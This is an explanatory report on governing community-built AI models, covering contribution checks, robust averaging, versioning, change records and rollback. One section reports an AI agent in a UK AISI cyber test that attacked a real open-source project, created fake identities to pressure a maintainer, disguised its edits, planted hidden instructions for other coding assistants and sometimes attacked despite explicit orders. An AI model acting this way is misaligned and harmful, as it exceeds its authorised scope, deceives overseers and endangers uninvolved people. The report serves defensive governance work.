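Identity checks make it harder to run many accounts, but they also deter people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Maintainers can use a contributor's record to decide which updates to review most closely. They shouldn't skip tests because of a good record, since a patient attacker can build one before abusing it, or steal the account of someone who already has one.

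For changed weights, the most reliable defence is to ask for the data and recipe instead and run the training on the project's own computers. The contributor then can't hide anything in the weights that isn't in the data or the recipe. This requires a full training run, and the result may not match the contributor's weights exactly because different computers can round numbers differently, so maintainers have to compare how the two models behave. If the data contains a backdoor, retraining will reproduce it.

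Checking only part of the training takes less computation. Suppose a contributor saves the weights at regular intervals, dividing the run into 100 stretches, and maintainers repeat ten stretches chosen at random. The maintainers have about a 90% chance of repeating at least one tampered stretch if the contributor tampered with 20, but only a 10% chance if the contributor tampered with one.

Hospitals can't hand over patient records so that someone else can repeat the training. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) proposes that each site attach a cryptographic proof that its update follows an agreed rule, such as reaching a minimum quality on the site's own data. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data. The coordinator must also prove that it combined the accepted updates correctly. But the site's proof doesn't show that its data is genuine, so a site could produce a valid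 proof using invented patients. A site can also prove every step of training, but each step then requires extra computation.

### Checking volunteers' machines

Stockfish's test games run on volunteers' computers, and a faulty or dishonest machine could return false results. According to Stockfish, Fishtest uses a chi-squared test to find machines whose results differ significantly from the norm. The test compares the number of times each outcome occurred, $O$, with the number expected, $E$:

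$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here is a simplified version with three outcomes. Suppose that 26% of games across all machines are wins, 48% are draws and 26% are losses. A machine that plays 200 games should report about 52 wins, 96 draws and 52 losses. If it reports 75, 80 and 45, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{23^2}{52} + \frac{16^2}{96} + \frac{7^2}{52} \approx 13.8$$

Chance alone produces a value this high about one time in 1,000. In a pool of 1,000 honest machines, one would probably look this odd, so the project needs a stricter limit or a second check before it excludes anyone. An odd result may also come from an overloaded computer rather than cheating.

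Small lies are harder to catch. A machine that reports 55 wins, 96 draws and 49 losses has an ordinary chi-squared value of 0.35, yet those results make an equally strong program look about 10 Elo better. If one person's accounts supplied a tenth of all the games and skewed all their results this way, the measured gain would rise by about 1 Elo, close to the 1.2 Elo that the network Stockfish adopted in November 2025 gained in its short test. The accounts' 13,000 or so games would look very suspicious if pooled, but the project would first have to know that the accounts belonged to the same person.

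### Averages that resist outliers

In federated averaging, one extreme update can outweigh all the others. Suppose three hospitals with 50%, 30% and 20% of the data propose changes of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.9 to one weight. The weighted mean is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times (-0.9) = 0.05$$

If the third hospital sends −9 instead, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point, the mean becomes −1.57, even though the two larger hospitals both sent positive values. A coordinator who uses the unweighted median, the middle of the three values, gets 0.1 in both cases.

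The median can also discard an honest hospital's correct update. Suppose another weight matters only for a rare disease, which the third hospital alone treats. The first two hospitals propose no change, and the third correctly proposes +0.9. The weighted mean raises the weight by 0.18, and further rounds can raise it more. The median is zero in every round, so the shared model never learns about the disease from the third hospital.

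An unweighted median also gives every site the same influence, so anyone who can register under several names gains more. If the sender of −9 adds two fake hospitals that send the same value, the five updates are −9, −9, −9, 0.1 and 0.4, and the median is −9. The method works only if the partners know that each site is real.

Another option is to limit the size of each update. With a limit of 1, the coordinator would cut −9 to −1 and get a weighted mean of 0.03, while the honest +0.9 for the rare disease would count in full. George and colleagues note that harmful updates can stay within such limits, and a dishonest site could send −1 in every round. They add that methods for excluding outliers rely on an honest coordinator who can see every update, and often assume that the sites have similar data, which hospitals usually don't.

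### Treating contributors' scores as claims

*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, Karthick S and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks the scores sites report for themselves. Ten simulated sites trained a small model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each update came with a signed report that included a fairness score, based on how often the model predicted a high income for men and for women. An independent verifier recalculated the scores on separate, trusted data. The system quarantined any site whose reported score differed from the verifier's by more than 0.0241, and gave less weight to updates that looked unusual or broke the fairness rule.

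The table shows how often four methods acted against the dishonest sites in the final round, by excluding an update or reducing its weight.

| Method | Harmful updates | False reports | Checking time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 0% | 0% | 3.82 ms |
| Averaging with an outlier filter | 100% | 0% | 4.05 ms |
| New system without rechecking | 100% | 0% | 4.45 ms |
| New system with rechecking | 100% | 100% | 173.67 ms |

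Only independent rechecking caught the false reports, and it caught all 250 over 25 rounds and five repeats of the experiment. This is clear evidence for recalculating contributors' scores, at least when the scores are heavily inflated. The dishonest sites had raised theirs by up to 0.25, about ten times the difference the system tolerates.

The evidence on harmful updates is weaker. The full system cut the average influence of a malicious site from 10% to 0.37%, but the simple outlier filter also detected every harmful update. The final model was 84.04% accurate with the full system and 84.07% accurate with ordinary averaging. The attack did so little damage to an undefended model that the experiment can't show how well the system would protect against a more effective attack.

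The system often penalized honest sites. When all ten sites were honest but had data on different kinds of people, the outlier check flagged 9.68% of their updates. In the final rounds of the five repeats, the system quarantined 15 of 50 honest updates, four because they kept looking unusual and 11 because their reported scores didn't match the verifier's. The sites behind those 11 had probably measured their scores on local data that differed from the verifier's. The system also reduced the weight of another 26 updates for breaking the fairness rule, so at most nine of the 50 avoided a penalty.

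When the honest sites had similar data, the system still acted against 99.76% of their updates. The rule allowed a gap of ten percentage points between men and women, but even the model trained by honest sites had a gap of 17.5 points. The system had a 100% success rate against biased sites, but it can't distinguish them from honest ones because it penalises nearly every site.

Rechecking took about 45 times as long as the processing for ordinary averaging. It still took under a fifth of a second per round, which hospitals would hardly notice, but the model was tiny and a large one would take much longer to recheck. The false alarms are a more serious problem. A quarantine should first lead to a question for the contributor, as when the coordinator of the collapsed-lung model asked the fourth hospital about its labels.

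### Submissions written by AI

AI agents can write submissions much faster than volunteers can check them. If a project's reviewers have ten hours a week in total and each review takes an hour, they can keep up with eight submissions a week. If agents raise the number to 40, the backlog grows by 30 a week, even if every submission is honest.

Some open-source projects have banned AI-written work, while others require contributors to disclose it or name a person who takes responsibility for it. A ban is hard to enforce because reviewers often can't tell who or what wrote a submission, and disclosure depends on contributors' honesty. *Why trustworthy AI starts with community governance* (Wheeler, 2026) presents the policy adopted by Fedora, a community version of Linux, as a balance between transparency and contributors' freedom to choose their tools.

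In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 50 software projects and found that none had a complete set of rules for AI-assisted submissions. They propose a manifest, a file in the project's repository that both people and AI agents can read. It divides changes into risk classes and states what evidence each class needs, who must confirm it, and what blocks a submission. The contributor's agent can prepare the evidence, a person confirms it, and a maintainer decides. A project that maintains an AI model could put documentation fixes in the lowest class and changed weights in the highest, where contributors would have to supply the data and recipe behind them.

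In a test with 15 reviewers, those using material prepared under the manifest identified the exact risk class in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without it. A separate group of 15 people used agents to prepare 45 submissions, of which 41 passed a strict format check. The manifest made the project's rules easier to apply, but the experiment didn't test whether reviewers caught more faulty work. Every participant was also trying to follow the rules, whereas a dishonest contributor can fill in the same forms with false answers.

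### The AI agent that attacked a real project

In July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, was supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. According to SC Media, the agent believed that infecting an outside developer's project would give it control of the target, partly because the developer's email domain also appeared in the test network's records.

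The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent in the tests posted details of how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

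A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it safely on an isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm, but called the margin "narrow" in several cases because it depended on people being alert. Across 122 test runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

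AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined why the model attacked. The team replayed the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked every time, though when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After the team added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in three of 25 trials. Maintainers therefore can't count on a notice in their contribution guide to stop an agent like this.

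The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 0% to 8% of runs, with Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 at 0%. These rates may not predict how the models behave elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved better.

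When Mythos 5 gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an email or GitHub account. Checks on new accounts can therefore stop some attacks, though more capable agents may get past them. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and projects that receive submissions need to meet the same standard.

The people who stopped this attack could read the code, but if an agent submitted a backdoored set of weights and used several accounts to report good test results, reviewers would have no suspicious line of code to find. A model project can prepare for this by ignoring support from accounts it can't verify, running its own tests, and training from a submitted recipe instead of accepting weights from strangers. It can also require a real person to take responsibility for every submission, whether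 or not AI wrote it.

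## Numbering versions, recording changes and withdrawing a faulty release

When a project accepts an update, each user must then decide whether to install it. The version number indicates roughly how much the update might disrupt their work, and the change record gives the details. If the release proves faulty, both help users tell whether they are running it and which earlier version they can go back to.

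### Major, minor and patch numbers

Many software projects number their versions with three figures, such as 2.4.1, under rules first written by the programmer Tom Preston-Werner. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* defines these figures, in order, as the major, minor and patch numbers. Maintainers raise the major number for any change that breaks an existing use. If existing uses still work, they raise the minor number for new features and the patch number for bug fixes. Raising one number resets those after it to zero, so the version after 2.4.1 might be 2.5.0 or 3.0.0. A program that needs a feature introduced in 3.1.0 can then accept any version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0.

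The numbering rules depend on a declared public interface, the exact commands and formats that other people may rely on. Without one, nobody can tell whether a change breaks anything. A model has such an interface, but its users also rely on its behavior, which few projects have documented.

In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, Raffel suggested how patch, minor and major releases could work for models. A patch could change only the weights, perhaps a small subset of them, without significantly reducing performance on the tasks the project supports. A minor release could change the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) but keep most of the weights. A major release could replace the whole model while serving the same uses. Raffel considers a new version backward compatible if it still performs as intended on the supported tasks and handles the same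 types of input and output.

### Three updates that are hard to number

Suppose maintainers use a small adapter to make a language model refuse more dangerous requests, and its scores on the supported tasks stay the same. Under Raffel's scheme this is a patch, because the list of supported tasks leaves out refusals. But suppose a pharmacy's app sends the model 1,000 questions a day about drug doses, and the share it refuses rises from 2% to 20%. Then 180 more questions a day go unanswered, and if the app installs patches automatically, the pharmacy gets this change without agreeing to it. A project can add a fixed set of harmless and harmful requests to its tests, and treat a large rise or fall in refusals as a breaking change.

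Suppose a model with a new architecture gets 800 of 1,000 test questions right, the same as the old one. If it keeps few of the old weights, it is a major release under Raffel's scheme, even if every user could switch without noticing. Software maintainers would normally ignore an internal change like that when numbering a release. But even with equal scores, the new model could get up to 200 questions wrong that the old one got right (negative flips). It may also need more memory or newer software. Maintainers have to check both before choosing a version number.

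Replacing the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens and numbers them, can break adapters and apps even if most of the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a model has eight billion weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each with 4,096 weights in an input table and 4,096 in an output table. The two tables hold about 1.05 billion weights, or 13% of the model. Raffel's scheme would allow a minor release that replaced them, because most of the weights would remain and the model would still take in and produce text. But adapters trained on the old version would malfunction, because token 5,000 might now stand for a different word. An app that cuts documents into pieces of 8,000 tokens to fit a limit of 8,192 would also fail if the new tokenizer needed 10% more tokens for the same text.

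Other schemes define major and minor versions differently. *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026), on models that run in mobile-phone networks, counts a new architecture as a major version and a security patch as a minor one. In *AWML*, Tanaka, Thapa and colleagues (2025) describe the numbering of models for Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving vehicles. The major number is tied to the settings of the software that loads the model, so engineers know to check their own code when that number changes.

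Autoware's approach suits users better than Raffel's because it depends on how much work an update creates for them, not on how many weights it changes. A community project could extend this approach to model behaviour by raising the major number when users have to change or recheck something, the minor number when the model improves and every declared behaviour stays within published limits, and the patch number for narrow fixes that meet the same limits. The numbers' reliability would depend on the tests used to check those limits. The refusal update and the new tokenizer would be major releases, and the new architecture's release level would depend on its test results.

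### What model makers do now

Few model makers follow a standard rule for numbering versions. For *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues examined 52,227 language models. They read 384 of the names by hand and found 148 different ways of combining parts such as the base model, size and task. Only 3,471 of all the names (6.6%) included a version such as "v2" or "v1.1", though this count misses version numbers written without the "v".

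According to the study's summary, 40.87% of changes to weight files appear in neither the version name nor the documentation. The detailed results instead give 40.87% as the share of all 1,282,874 file changes that affected weight files. That is about 524,000 changes, or 151 for every model with a version in its name. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because a large model's weights often fill several files and one update can change them all. Even so, someone who downloads the same model in March and again in June may get different weights under the same name.

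The same study concludes that people often choose between major and minor numbers arbitrarily, because six of nine kinds of change, including changes to the data and architecture, were about as common in both. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from the documentation of 71 major releases and 40 minor ones, too few to reveal a moderate difference. The team did find a difference when they compared the files themselves. The size of the weight files differed in 67% of major releases and 48% of minor ones, and the base model differed in 13% of major releases and no minor ones. File size is also a poor measure of change, because further training usually changes the weights without changing the file's size.

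For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. The two groups differed significantly on where to record 16 of 20 kinds of information. For example, 67.5% of producers put training settings in the README, a general description file, while 42.0% of users expected them in a configuration file. Some of the disagreement may only be about terminology. Most producers put test results in the README and many users look for them in the model card, which on Hugging Face is normally part of the README.

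Producers and users both put a naming standard among their top three reforms. Producers' other two choices were compulsory semantic versioning and a diagram of each model's ancestry, while users chose a compulsory model-card template and disclosure of the models and data behind each release. Better version numbers would therefore meet only part of what users need. Only about 7% of the producers and 5% of the users the team contacted replied, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of problem than to how common they are.

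### Identifying a version exactly

People can attach a version number to the wrong file. A hash identifies the file itself, so Stockfish includes part of each network's hash in the network's name. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* forbids changing a version after its release, and a published hash lets users check that nobody has changed it.

Projects with very large models can hash each part separately. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes this so that software has to recheck only the changed parts. If an update alters two layers out of 32, the other 30 keep their old hashes, so users can also see which layers changed. Git-Theta saves storage space in a similar way.

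Two people can run the same weights file and get different results. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list hardware, software versions and quantization (storing weights less precisely to save memory) among the causes. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a method in which minor versions add refinements on top of an unchanged shipped file, which changes the model's behaviour but not the file's hash. Only a major version produces a new file and hash. A project using this method would have to hash the refinements too.

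Parts of a system can also depend on one another without any software checking that they match. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, give the example of an adapter, which needs the exact base model it was trained on. They also point out that you can't tell from a hash how the weights were produced.

An exact record must include the hash of the weights, the versions of the data, code and settings, the test results, and the approval. For a hospital federation, Gorkhali and Shrestha add the hospitals that took part in each round, the privacy settings, the averaging method and each hospital's own results.

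Datasets can have their own version numbers. *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) proposes a major number for changes that stop existing programs from reading the data, a minor number for new fields or documents, and a patch number for corrections. The data's version number doesn't determine the model's. In the collapsed-lung example, the fourth hospital's change of 19 labels from positive to negative was only a patch to its dataset, but a model trained on the corrected labels could behave differently on many X-rays.

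### What a change record should say

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how well companies report changes to the models they run online. They define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects users. Their scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups and a maximum of 37 points. The nine companies that offer their own models averaged 16.4 points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

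The scorecard adapts well to a community project. The last column of this table suggests what the project's change record should contain.

| Group of questions | Findings | Entry for a community model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | All nine companies use versioned names. Two publish a list of the exact version behind each general name. | Version number and full hash |
| Change log | Eight publish one. Two mark the changes that affect safety. | What changed and why, with safety changes marked |
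| Different services | None of the seven companies assessed discloses the exact version behind its chatbot. | Whether the public demonstration runs the same version as the download |
| Retirement | Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service 143 days before the date Amazon listed. | The date when support ends, and who else hosts the model |
| Safety tests | Seven publish figures. One names the exact version tested. | Results, each with the hash of the version tested |
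| Repeatability | Fixing the random seed helps only while the version stays the same. | Settings and software needed to repeat the tests |
| Outside monitoring | Three have terms that allow outsiders to run benchmarks. | Permission to test the model, and an address for reporting faults |

None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in the safety report. A project that publishes its weights can easily do this by including the file's hash in the report, because anyone can calculate the hash of a downloaded file and compare the two. Replicate, one of the hosting companies in the study, similarly identifies each version by a hash.

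The scores measure what companies disclose, not how often they make silent updates. One person did the scoring, using public documents and standard access to the services, and a co-author then checked the evidence. A different scorer might therefore have judged some borderline answers differently.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a change needs reporting. Replacing a component such as a tokenizer, filter or hidden instruction would require a log entry within a fixed time. A measurable shift in behaviour would require new documentation, and a large change in abilities or refusals a full set of new tests. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. A community project could adopt the same rules, which would cover both the refusal update and the new tokenizer, however few weights changed.

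Users also need to know where a model came from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 498 had a model card, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had generated training data or shaped the model's behaviour. If one of those other models turns out to be faulty, users can't tell whether theirs has inherited the fault.

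Suppose that the collapsed-lung candidate passes its retest at Hospital 5, with the same proportions of fixes and breaks as before. Its entry might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.4.0, replacing 2.3.0. The full hashes of both files follow. |
| Change | Adds 1,382 X-rays from Hospital 4. The architecture, image format and form of the answers stay the same. |
| Built from | Version numbers for all five datasets, the training code, the settings and the averaging method. No other model supplied data. |
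| Gains | 89.6% of 4,000 test X-rays correct, up from 88.0%. |
| Known regressions | Of the 3,520 X-rays that 2.3.0 got right, 2.4.0 gets 132 wrong. On a larger set of 1,200 from Hospital 5, it fixes 51 and breaks 75, a net loss of 2.0 points. Of those 75, 40 came from portable machines. |
| Advice | Hospitals that take many portable X-rays should run both versions side by side before switching. |
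| Approval | Committee vote after the retest, with a link to the decision record. The university is the legal releaser. |
| Way back | 2.3.0 stays available, with support until 30 June 2028. |

Maintainers will be most tempted to leave out the entry on regressions, as Stockfish's developers did in their release note about the small network. A hospital outside the partnership can't see the committee's debate about Hospital 5, so without this entry it would know only that the new version scores 1.6 points higher.

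### Limited trial, triggers and rollback

Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend that each hospital check a new version locally, then give it to a small pilot group before everyone else. The safest pilot runs both versions on every X-ray but shows doctors only the old version's answers. Patients face no new risk, and the hospital can count disagreements between the versions before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis.

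The two versions disagreed about whether a lung had collapsed in 126 of the 1,200 test images from Hospital 5, or 10.5%. A pilot with 500 X-rays should therefore produce about 52 disagreements. If the hospital's images have not changed since the tests, the chance of 70 or more disagreements is below 1%. A result that high suggests something has changed, such as the hospital using a new scanner.

The partners should agree before the pilot which results will trigger action and what that action will be. They might pause the pilot after seventy disagreements until a radiologist has read the disputed images. They might end it immediately after one confirmed miss of a large collapsed lung that the old version caught.

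A pilot is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. A fault that affects one X-ray in 1,000 has a 39% chance of appearing in a pilot of 500 X-rays, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full release, with the same triggers and separate figures for each hospital.

If a serious fault appears after the full release, each hospital goes back to version 2.3.0, including its code and settings, because restoring the weights alone may not be enough. Cesarano and Monperrus describe systems that search documents using an index built by one particular model. If an operator restores the old model but keeps the new index, the searches return poor results without an error message. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend a single file that lists the exact version of every part, so that operators can restore a combination known to work.

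The maintainers must not replace the faulty file with a good one under the same number, or two different models would both be called 2.4.0. They can instead publish the 2.3.0 weights again as 2.4.1. Systems that automatically install the newest patch will then receive the safe version, and anyone can confirm what it is by checking that its hash matches that of 2.3.0. Returning to the old weights also brings back any faults that 2.4.0 had fixed, and the notice to users should mention them.

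Rollback is possible only if the old version still exists. In the Hugging Face naming study, 57% of the sampled major versions and 65% of the minor ones had no earlier or later version in the owner's account. Some never had another version, for example because the maker stopped at v1, so the share with deleted versions is lower. Keeping every version in one place would make old ones easier to find, but 42% of the producers in the 2026 survey expected people to resist a rule requiring this. One said that separate version pages often serve different purposes.

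### Telling users, and the copies nobody can recall

A notice of withdrawal should give the version number and hash, describe the fault and how to recognise it, and tell users which version to install instead. It should also help them find past errors. Suppose Hospital 5 used version 2.4.0 for 12 days and took 60 X-rays a day. If it recorded the version behind each answer, it can rerun those 720 X-rays through 2.3.0. At the rate seen in the tests, the two versions would disagree on about 76 of them, and a radiologist would have to recheck only those. Without that record, the hospital may not know which patients to recheck.

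The partners can call one another, but they can't reach everyone who has downloaded the model. A downloaded file runs without contacting its publisher, and the publisher usually has no list of who holds copies. The project could add code that checks for a withdrawal notice before the model runs, but users can delete that code. Users may also store the weights less precisely, merge them with another model or publish them under a new name, and searching for the original hash won't find any altered copies. Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or correct later uses.

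In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could do this systematically because no record connected the dataset to all the models built from it. If every derivative had listed its parent models and datasets, the publishers could have received a warning, though each would still have had to choose to act on it.

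### Pinning, safety fixes and the end of support

Users can protect a system from unexpected changes by pinning it to one exact model version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes not doing so as a fault in the program. It contrasts "gpt-4o", a general name that the provider can point at newer models, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall show that the general name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. Such changes can be large. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

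Pinning works better with published weights than with a hosted model because the user can keep the file. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model, and to store a copy if they can, since the publisher may later change or remove the original.

But a pinned system also keeps its faults. Software teams often compromise by accepting patches automatically and testing everything else first. That is riskier for models, where a small correction can have side effects that nobody tested for. Whether to wait depends on how harmful the known fault is and how likely the fix is to cause a new one.

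Suppose the current version has a known fault that makes it miss one collapsed lung in every 2,000 X-rays, and a hospital takes 60 X-rays a day. If the hospital tests the fix for 14 days before installing it, it will process 840 X-rays with the faulty version and miss 0.42 cases on average. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the fix causes a worse fault, which misses one case in every 200 X-rays and takes 14 days to notice. Installing the fix at once would then lead to 0.05 × 840/200 = 0.21 missed cases on average, so the hospital should not wait. Waiting is better if the chance of a worse fault is above 10%, assuming the hospital's tests would catch it.

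Maintainers can make this choice easier by releasing a safety fix separately from other improvements. Users then have less to test, and those who dislike a recent change don't have to accept it to get the fix. If the fix is an adapter, though, it fits only the version it was trained on. A project that supports versions 1.9, 2.3 and 2.4 has to train and test three adapters to fix the same fault.

This is why a project needs to set a date for the end of support. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* says that maintainers should announce the removal of a feature in the documentation and in at least one minor release beforehand, so that users have time to adapt. A model project can do the same for whole versions. When an owner stops supporting a model it runs online, the model usually becomes unavailable. Downloaded weights keep working, so users can easily miss that the fixes have stopped. The hospitals'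 change record therefore gives the end-of-support date for version 2.3.0 when 2.4.0 comes out, while users are deciding whether to move.

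## What committee control costs and what the alternatives offer

Reviewers spend time supporting old versions while new submissions keep arriving. When they have too little time, contributors wait for months or give up. Committees can also favour insiders or make it unclear who is responsible for a bad release. Some projects have tried other arrangements, which have their own drawbacks.

### When submissions outrun reviewers

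Suppose a project receives 30 submissions a month, and two reviewers each spend three hours on every one. Review then takes 180 hours a month. Five reviewers who each give 20 hours a month supply only 100, enough for about 17 submissions, so the backlog grows by about 13 a month. After a year, 160 submissions are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly ten months for review.

Using one reviewer per submission would cut the work to 90 hours. But if each reviewer notices 60% of hidden faults, one reviewer would miss 40% of them, while two working independently would miss 16%.

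An automatic screen can return incomplete or badly formatted submissions before anyone reads them. If it returns 12 of the 30 submissions each month, reviewing the other 18 takes 108 hours and the backlog grows by only about one a month. Reviewers can also read related submissions together. Suppose a batch of three takes each reviewer five hours, instead of nine hours to read them separately. Without screening, ten batches take all 100 available hours, leaving no spare time for a busy month. With screening, six batches take 60 hours, leaving 40 for the backlog. If the screen returns the same share of the 160 waiting submissions, the reviewers can clear the remaining 96 in eight months.

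The screen will sometimes return good work. If ten of the 30 submissions deserve acceptance and the screen wrongly returns one, its contributor can fix the problem and resubmit. That is a small loss compared with the original arrangement, in which about four of the ten good submissions join the backlog every month. The risk with batching is that a reviewer who has just approved two similar submissions may read the third less carefully.

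Marin, the language-model project that began at Stanford, makes contributors do some of the screening. In its contributor guide, Marin tells them to run formatting checks and tests before asking for a review, and warns that it is unlikely to merge typo fixes or style changes. It accepts work done with AI agents, but not an unsolicited change that an agent produced in one attempt, because that "costs us more to review than it cost you to file".

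For experiments that need a lot of compute, Marin also asks the contributor to predict the result in public, run a very small trial and estimate how much compute the full experiment will need. Reviewers look at the code and the trial before the project provides compute for the full experiment. Suppose a trial takes ten chip-hours and a full experiment takes 1,000. Running 20 full experiments would take 20,000 chip-hours, but if the project ran a trial of each first and ruled out 15, the total would fall to 5,200.

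Small trials can't reveal every problem. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights whose error began jumping repeatedly after about 70,000 training steps. The team had started with a standard design and the data mix that had worked best for a smaller model. Several adjustments failed, and the jumps stopped only after the team changed the architecture partway through training.

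### Objections to committees

Delaying a good update harms users. If the five hospitals with the collapsed-lung model each take 60 X-rays a day, together they take 9,000 a month. Version 2.4.0 is 1.6 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor, so each month of delay means about 144 more wrong answers. Deadlines and a faster route for safety fixes reduce this harm, but any review that takes time will cause some.

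Review can also help a project correct harm faster. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) compared three ways of running a shared collection of prompts (written instructions for a language model) about city planning in Montréal. In the open version, anyone with an account could contribute. In the curated version, maintainers applied a checklist and quotas for different social groups. The third version added a veto that let organisations representing those groups have a harmful prompt quarantined immediately. Harmful outputs took an average of 30.5 hours to deal with in the open version, 11.8 in the curated version and 5.6 in the version with the veto.

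Those times come from 50 made-up incidents per version, and replacing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model. Still, the results suggest that a committee should give someone the power to suspend a release immediately, even if approving one takes weeks.

*The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026) argues that openness produced quality in machine learning, which advanced because researchers shared tasks, code and benchmarks, and competed in public. This answers another objection, that a project has to choose between openness and quality, and it is a good argument for publishing methods and tests. It is a weaker argument for accepting work from everyone, because a bad entry in a public competition just loses, while a project with one shared model has to spend time rejecting bad contributions.

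Mushkani's experiment gives mixed support for review. A language model choosing between contested planning options made a neutral choice 24% of the time when given a single author's prompt. All three shared collections raised this to between 48% and 52%, so having many authors seems to have mattered more than having reviewers. Satisfaction among people from six social groups rose from 4.35 out of 7 for the single author's prompt to 4.92 for the curated collection and 5.48 for the collection with a veto. The open collection has no matching score, so that rise may not be due to review either.

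Common standards can also exclude people whose needs are unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A shared project that required every contributor to accept one open licence would have to refuse those recordings. The project could still share its file formats and tests with the broadcaster and let it keep a separate model or adapter. Mushkani suggests a similar arrangement in which neighbourhood collections feed a citywide one. Local groups then have to update their own parts after each shared release, which is hardest for the smallest.

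The last objection is that when five people approve a release, each can blame the other four. Projects can reduce this problem by giving individuals specific jobs. Marin's guidelines assign every reported problem or experiment to one person, who is responsible for completing the work. The *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) names the people who led each part of the project's largest training run, since long author lists make it hard to tell who did what. A committee can keep its shared vote and name one person to confirm that the evidence is complete, while the institution named in its charter stays legally responsible for the release.

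### How InstructLab's community model ended

On 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced that it would split into separate components and directed people to two replacement tools, one for generating training data and one for training models. A Red Hat team hosts both.

InstructLab's repository of contributed questions and answers, main program, community rules and web interface are now read-only archives, though its older training library is still open. People can contribute code to the new tools, but the public can no longer add skills or facts to the shared model. According to an unofficial copy of one edit, InstructLab replaced a line on its documentation's front page about letting anyone shape AI through "contributed updates". Its GitHub page still describes the old mission of improving IBM's Granite models together.

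The documented explanation covers only maintenance and independent development of the tools. The announcement doesn't mention money, computing power, reviewers' workload or the quality of the contributions. It refers to "a strategic decision" without naming who made it.

Several other explanations are plausible. Repeated retraining may have cost too much, reviewers may have fallen behind, or the contributions may have added little as the underlying models improved. The sponsors may also have seen more demand from companies that wanted to tune models privately, which would fit the new emphasis on tools. Without records of training costs, review times and test scores before and after each round, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

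Lack of interest looks less likely, at least at the start. GitHub users had made about 1,300 copies of the contributions repository. People normally do this before proposing a change, which suggests that many at least considered contributing. The number of copies doesn't show how many finished a submission or had one accepted.

### Depending on a sponsor

Red Hat and IBM lead InstructLab, according to the project. Its volunteers' question files had no effect on the model until someone paid for the computing needed to use them, so a project like this can lose its model even if every contributor wants to continue.

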